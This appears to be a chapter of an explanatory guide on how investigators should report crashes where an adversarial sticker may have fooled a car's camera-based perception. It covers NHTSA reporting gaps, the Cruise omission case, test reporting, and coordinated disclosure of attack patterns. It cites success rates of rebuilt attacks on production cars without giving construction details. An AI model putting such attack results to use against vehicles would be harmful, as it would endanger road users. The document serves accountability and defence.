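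ATSB notes that people understand "possible" in widely different ways, so the word needs a qualification, such as "possible but very unlikely". If the evidence is lost or nobody collected it, the right finding is "undetermined", which is not a step on the scale. ATSB similarly says investigators should not use expressions of low probability to describe a lack of evidence. ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* has a category for factors that increased risk but may not have contributed. A sticker whose effect remains uncertain could go in that category.

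The prior is so uncertain that investigators should call an attack "probable" only if that finding would still hold with attacks ten times rarer than they assume. In the invented example, the lower rate reduces the probability from 66% to 16%, so the finding would be "possible but unlikely".

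## What a public report of the finding should contain

Investigators who conclude that an adversarial pattern caused an error in a car's perception system have no standard form for reporting it. Existing forms were designed for ordinary crashes, so they would usually have to describe the finding in free text, which the public may not be able to read.

### Where a finding would go today

The NTSB investigates few crashes, but its reports have the most room for such a finding. A report describes the facts of a crash, analyses them and ends with findings, a probable cause and recommendations. The board also publishes a docket of evidence such as staff reports, photographs and interview transcripts. The report could include a finding that a sticker hid a stop sign, and the docket could include the test results.

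NHTSA receives far more reports under its standing order on crash reporting. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates 9,574 reports a year, including updates, with about two hours of work for each. Companies must report the most serious crashes within five days. Nobody could complete a removal test in five days, so a first report could contain at most a suspicion.

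A company would have to report a later finding to NHTSA as an update. Under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that learns something materially new about a crash it reported within five days must file an updated report by the middle of the following month. This duty covers only certain fields, including the free-text narrative but not the version of the driving system. News of an altered sign should therefore trigger an update. Companies are also supposed to correct errors they discover. NHTSA expects updates to only 9% of the five-day reports on driver assistance and 4% of those on automated driving.

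NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the fields used under an earlier version of the order, none of which is for hostile input. One option for the state of the road covers lane markings that are "missing, degraded, or otherwise altered", which might fit a pattern that shifted the detected lane. The nearest option for a sticker on a sign is "Other, see Narrative", and the narrative is limited to 4,000 characters, or roughly 650 words. California DMV's *Collision Reporting Template* (2025) relies on NHTSA's definitions and also has no field for hostile input. It lacks the earlier federal field for lighting, so a company would have to mention low sun in the narrative.

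The public may see even less, because companies can claim that the narrative, the system version and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions are confidential. NHTSA removes the text from the public version even if it has not yet ruled on the claim. Consumer Reports (2026) objected that narratives help researchers and the public understand how a crash happened. After an attack, the narrative might be the only field that mentions the altered object. NHTSA's public files give only the month and year of a crash, and the agency may remove the address to protect privacy. Someone who noticed an odd sticker at a junction might therefore be unable to find out whether a reported crash happened there.

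NHTSA never hears about some crashes that an attack could cause. Suppose an automated car stops for a false stop sign and the car behind hits it, causing $800 of damage and no injuries. The operator doesn't have to report this, because the damage is below $1,000 and its own car was the one hit. A crash involving driver assistance doesn't have to be reported, however expensive, unless someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. NHTSA has also declined to require reports of near-misses, because they would create extra work for companies.

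The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025. Its 29 criteria are meant for AI of every kind, from hiring software to cars. Someone filing a report can use it to record that an AI system contributed to a death, but because the framework is so broad, they would probably have to put the details of a sticker and a removal test in the description of the incident.

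An extra field on the crash forms would record whether anyone had checked the scene, the camera and the original video for altered objects or unusual lights. Allowing "not checked" as an answer would separate crashes in which investigators found nothing from those in which nobody looked. If the field took one minute per report, it would add about 160 hours a year to the 19,208 hours NHTSA estimates for the whole scheme, an increase of less than 1%.

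NHTSA might well refuse to add the field. In May 2026 it kept the order unchanged and answered requests for more detail about crash scenes by saying that companies could use the narrative for that. But it plans to turn the order into a regulation, which may give people another chance to propose the field.

### What Cruise left out

A crash in October 2023 shows how much an incomplete report can leave out. According to the American Association for Justice's *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (2024), a hit-and-run vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped, then began moving again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

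NHTSA found that two of Cruise's reports failed to disclose what happened after the impact. At the time, the order required a first report within one day and an update within ten. The one-day deadline might excuse gaps in the first report, but the update was meant to fill them.

The shorter account, which left out the dragging, described a crash that another driver caused and that Cruise's car tried to avoid. It omitted a failure in how the car behaved after a collision, which other Cruise cars might repeat. Someone who read only that account would have had little reason to ask about the software.

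Under its agreement with NHTSA, Cruise had to pay a $1.5 million penalty. It also reviewed its earlier reports and amended four to add details about the role or performance of its driving system. According to Newsday, Cruise had by then suspended driverless operations nationwide, after California regulators called its cars a danger to the public, and recalled all 950 cars to update their software. The danger itself may explain much of this, so the effect of the omission alone is hard to estimate.

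After an attack, a manufacturer would similarly be tempted to truthfully report that a sticker hid a stop sign but leave out that its car then detected a van crossing the junction and braked too late.

### What happened, and to which car

The chronology should start before the suspicious object came into the camera's view and continue until the car's final stop. Each entry needs a source and an estimate of the clock error, so readers can judge which event came first.

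The chronology should also show whether a person or the software was driving at each moment. NHTSA's order counts a system as "engaged" if someone tried to switch it on in the 30 seconds before the crash, even if the attempt failed. Investigators who copied that word from a company's crash report could wrongly suggest that the software was driving.

The report has to describe the car more exactly than the crash forms require. NHTSA's earlier form had separate fields for the system, hardware and software versions, but California's template has only one field, for the version of the automation feature. NHTSA's current order describes that version as a name, "such as a trade name or other designator". A trade name can cover many software releases, and a pattern that fools one release may not fool the next.

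A public report should give the exact software release, the computer and camera hardware, and any changes the owner made. It should also include a hash of the perception model, so that another team can confirm it is testing the same model without the manufacturer having to publish it.

### Evidence and tests

On NHTSA's form, a company marks which kinds of data are available, such as video or data from the event data recorder. A blank box means only that the company hasn't reported having the data. The car may never have recorded it, or someone may have lost it.

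A public report should say why any evidence is missing. If the car never stores detection scores, the manufacturer may need to change the design. If the scores exist and the manufacturer refused to provide them, readers may reasonably trust its account less. If a shop's camera recorded over its footage from that evening because nobody asked for it in time, the police may need a better procedure. The report should also list what investigators asked for, when they asked and when they received it.

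The study of production cars by Wang and colleagues is a good model for reporting tests in several respects. It gives results as "100% (3/3)" or "0% (0/3)", so readers can see how few runs are behind each percentage. It includes the runs with unaltered signs and gives the light level, which was between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. It also explains that the team did only three runs for each combination because calculating statistical significance for each one might have taken more than 30, which was more than they could manage.

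A crash report should also include the team's definition of a miss, the date the team settled on it, and every run it discarded. Suppose a car misses a sign in 16 of 60 runs with a sticker, and all 16 misses happen on one evening with 20 runs. A report that covered only that evening would give a miss rate of 80%, but the rate over all 60 runs is 27%. The difference between evenings might be a clue to the conditions in which the sticker works, but readers can only judge that if they have all 60 results.

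The report should include a test result for each rival explanation, or a note that nobody tested it. A statement such as "The car detected a clean sign in 18 of 20 runs in the same light" gives readers something to check, unlike "We ruled out glare."

### Conclusions and consequences

The report should use a defined scale to rate the strength of the finding separately for cause, contribution and intent, and print the scale's definitions beside the ratings. It should also give the prior probability of an attack that investigators assumed, so that readers who disagree with it can redo the calculation.

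A report that attributes the perception failure to an attack should still give a full account of the driver's actions and the car's safeguards. It should cover where the driver was looking, what warnings the car gave and how much time the driver had to act on them. It should also explain whether another sensor, a stored map or automatic emergency braking could have prevented the crash. Manufacturers and regulators can often fix weaknesses in the safeguards without catching the attacker.

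Other drivers will want to know whether their own cars are exposed, so the report should list combinations of camera and software and mark which ones the team tested, which probably behave the same way and which are unknown. A list of brands would be a poor substitute, because a brand may use several perception systems and a supplier may sell the same system to several brands.

The list shouldn't become a ranking of manufacturers. By late 2024, Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported to NHTSA under the order, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. The article also cites the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who noted that Tesla has more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collects more real-time crash data. Similarly, the manufacturer that searches its video most carefully may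 find the most attacks.

For each remedy, the report should name who is responsible and give a deadline, since replacing the sign may take a day and a software update may take months. After the update, someone should repeat the removal test with the original object and test ordinary scenes, because training a model against one attack can make it perform worse in other situations. If there is a recall, the report should include its number, because NHTSA tracks recalls separately from crash reports.

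### Who paid, who checked and how corrections appear

In 2026, NHTSA declined to require independent verification of crash reports. It argued that verification would delay the reports, and that it investigates further where necessary. This makes sense for crash reports that serve as an early warning, but a finding of attack is a conclusion and may affect who has to pay.

The report should name the reviewers and state what they had access to, which tests they repeated and where they disagreed with the investigators. A reviewer who repeated a test by driving a car past the sign provides much stronger support for the finding than one who only read the draft.

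Investigators should also state who paid for the work, who supplied the car and the software, and what the suppliers received in return. They should disclose whether the manufacturer could delay publication or remove passages. Investigators often can't avoid using a manufacturer's help, and that help doesn't make a finding wrong. Wang and colleagues disclosed that their agreement with the companies required them to keep the tested cars anonymous, so readers know why the names are missing.

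NHTSA numbers the versions of a crash report and requires each update to be complete in itself. Readers don't have to piece together several documents, but they can't easily see what changed. When investigators correct a report, they should publish a complete new version with a dated list of changes and keep the old versions online. They could also state in advance what evidence would make them withdraw the finding, such as a passing car's video showing that the sticker went up after the crash.

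### Publishing or withholding the pattern

Whether to publish the pattern itself is the hardest decision, because it is both the central piece of evidence and possibly a working weapon.

Without the pattern, nobody outside the investigation can repeat the main test. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the three attacks they tried on production cars, and one of them came out noticeably different in similar conditions:

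| Attack | Success in the original paper | Success of the rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% |

The difference for SIB probably comes from the set-up. If experts with the original team's help can end up with a different attack, a defendant's expert with only a written description could hardly check a finding that there was an attack.

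Publishing the pattern would also let road crews look for it on other signs and manufacturers test it on their own cars. The person who put it up already has it, and passers-by may have posted photographs of it, so secrecy might mainly keep it from the people who could do something about it.

The case for withholding a successful pattern is that finding one is an attacker's main difficulty, since most patterns don't work on a given car. A crash report that printed the pattern and named the car, the software and the lighting would remove that difficulty for anyone with a printer. A research paper on a freely available detector helps an attacker much less. Reviewers and manufacturers can receive the pattern privately, and a written warning may be enough for everyone else until the cars are safe.

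The case for withholding the pattern seems stronger at first, while thousands of cars may still be vulnerable. It weakens as those cars receive an update, because the pattern becomes less useful to attackers but remains just as useful to people who want to check the finding. This favours delaying publication of the pattern over keeping it secret permanently.

Wang and colleagues protected the identity of the cars instead. Their paper includes pictures of the patterns, but they reveal only that the four models they tested are among these five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They describe this as the least anonymity that would protect the companies. They also reported the two successful attacks to the manufacturer of C2, the car that missed stop signs.

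This makes it harder for an attacker to choose a target, but it also means that an investigator with a crashed car from the list can't tell from the paper whether the attacks on its stop sign function worked, failed or never took place. Someone who owns one of the five models doesn't know whether it is C2, and if each is equally likely, the chance is 1 in 5. One of the five manufacturers also comes under suspicion although nobody tested its car.

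Crash investigators can rarely conceal the car's identity in this way, because police reports, press photographs or court papers will usually reveal it. Concealing it would also deprive the car's owners of a warning. Investigators therefore have to withhold the pattern, at least for a while.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise. Investigators first tell the manufacturer, any other companies that use the same perception system, and the road authority. They deposit the pattern and the original data under seal with a court or another body independent of the manufacturer. Named reviewers can examine the sealed material if they agree to keep it confidential. Investigators publish a hash of the sealed files immediately so that reviewers can detect any later changes.

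| Stage | What the public receives | What stays sealed |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as there is good evidence of a danger | A warning that names the affected cars and tells drivers what to do | The pattern and the evidence |
| First full report | The findings, the number of runs and misses, the hash and the release date | The pattern and any images detailed enough to copy it from |
| Release date | The pattern, the results of every run and the original video | Personal details and the manufacturer's model |

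The first report should include the date when the attack pattern will be released, because nobody can enforce a promise to publish it "when appropriate". In ordinary software security, a 90-day delay is common. Cars may need longer, since the manufacturer has to test the update for new dangers and some owners install updates late. But the manufacturer benefits from every delay, so an independent body should decide on extensions and publish its reasons. If no fix is possible, that body would have to weigh the remaining danger against the need for outside checks, and might release the pattern only to qualified laboratories.

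If the same pattern turns up on another sign, investigators may have to help road crews recognize it before the release date. A blurred or partly covered picture could be enough. But attackers often design patterns to withstand blur, so investigators should print the picture and test it on the affected car before publishing it.

### The same finding, written badly and well

The following crash, car and numbers are invented. A press office in a hurry might write:

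> Hackers caused the May 14 crash by attacking the car's AI with a special sticker. Tests confirmed that the car could not see the stop sign, and experts ruled out every other cause. The driver was not at fault. The manufacturer has fixed the problem, and other cars are safe.

The word "hackers" in the statement is misleading because nobody broke into the car's computer. The statement doesn't say which software the experts tested, how often the car missed the sign, or whether it also missed an unaltered one. It also clears the driver without describing what the driver was doing, and calls other cars safe without mentioning any tests of them.

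A better version is longer, but still fits on a page:

> At 7:42 p.m. on May 14, a Halden 4 under Level 2 control drove past a stop sign at 50 km/h and hit a van. The sign had a sticker on it. The car's software, version 7.3.1, is designed to stop for such signs, but its log contains no stop sign during the approach. The investigation team drove the same model and software past the preserved sign in similar low sun, and counted a miss if the car had not registered the sign by 32 metres before the stop line. The car missed the sign in 16 of 20 runs with the sticker, 3 of 20 with harmless stickers and 2 of 20 with a clean sign. A university laboratory repeated the runs with the sticker and the clean sign, and counted 15 and 1 misses out of 20. Low sun alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. The windscreen was clean and undamaged. The sticker probably caused the software to miss the sign.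 In simulation, the car stopped in time when it registered the sign, so the miss probably contributed to the crash. The driver also contributed by looking at a phone for four seconds. The car gave no warning. The sticker disturbed one public detector more than any of 99 harmless stickers did, but hardly affected three others. This suggests that someone computed the pattern to fool a model. The team does not know who put it up, when, or whether that person wanted to cause a crash. A nearby shop's camera had already recorded over the previous week's video when the team asked for it. About 41,000 cars have this software. The manufacturer plans to update them by September 1, and until then drivers should be ready to brake for every stop sign themselves. The team has not tested other models. The road authority paid for the investigation and the laboratory's work. The team will publish the pattern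 on December 1, and will list any corrections, with dates, at the top of this report.
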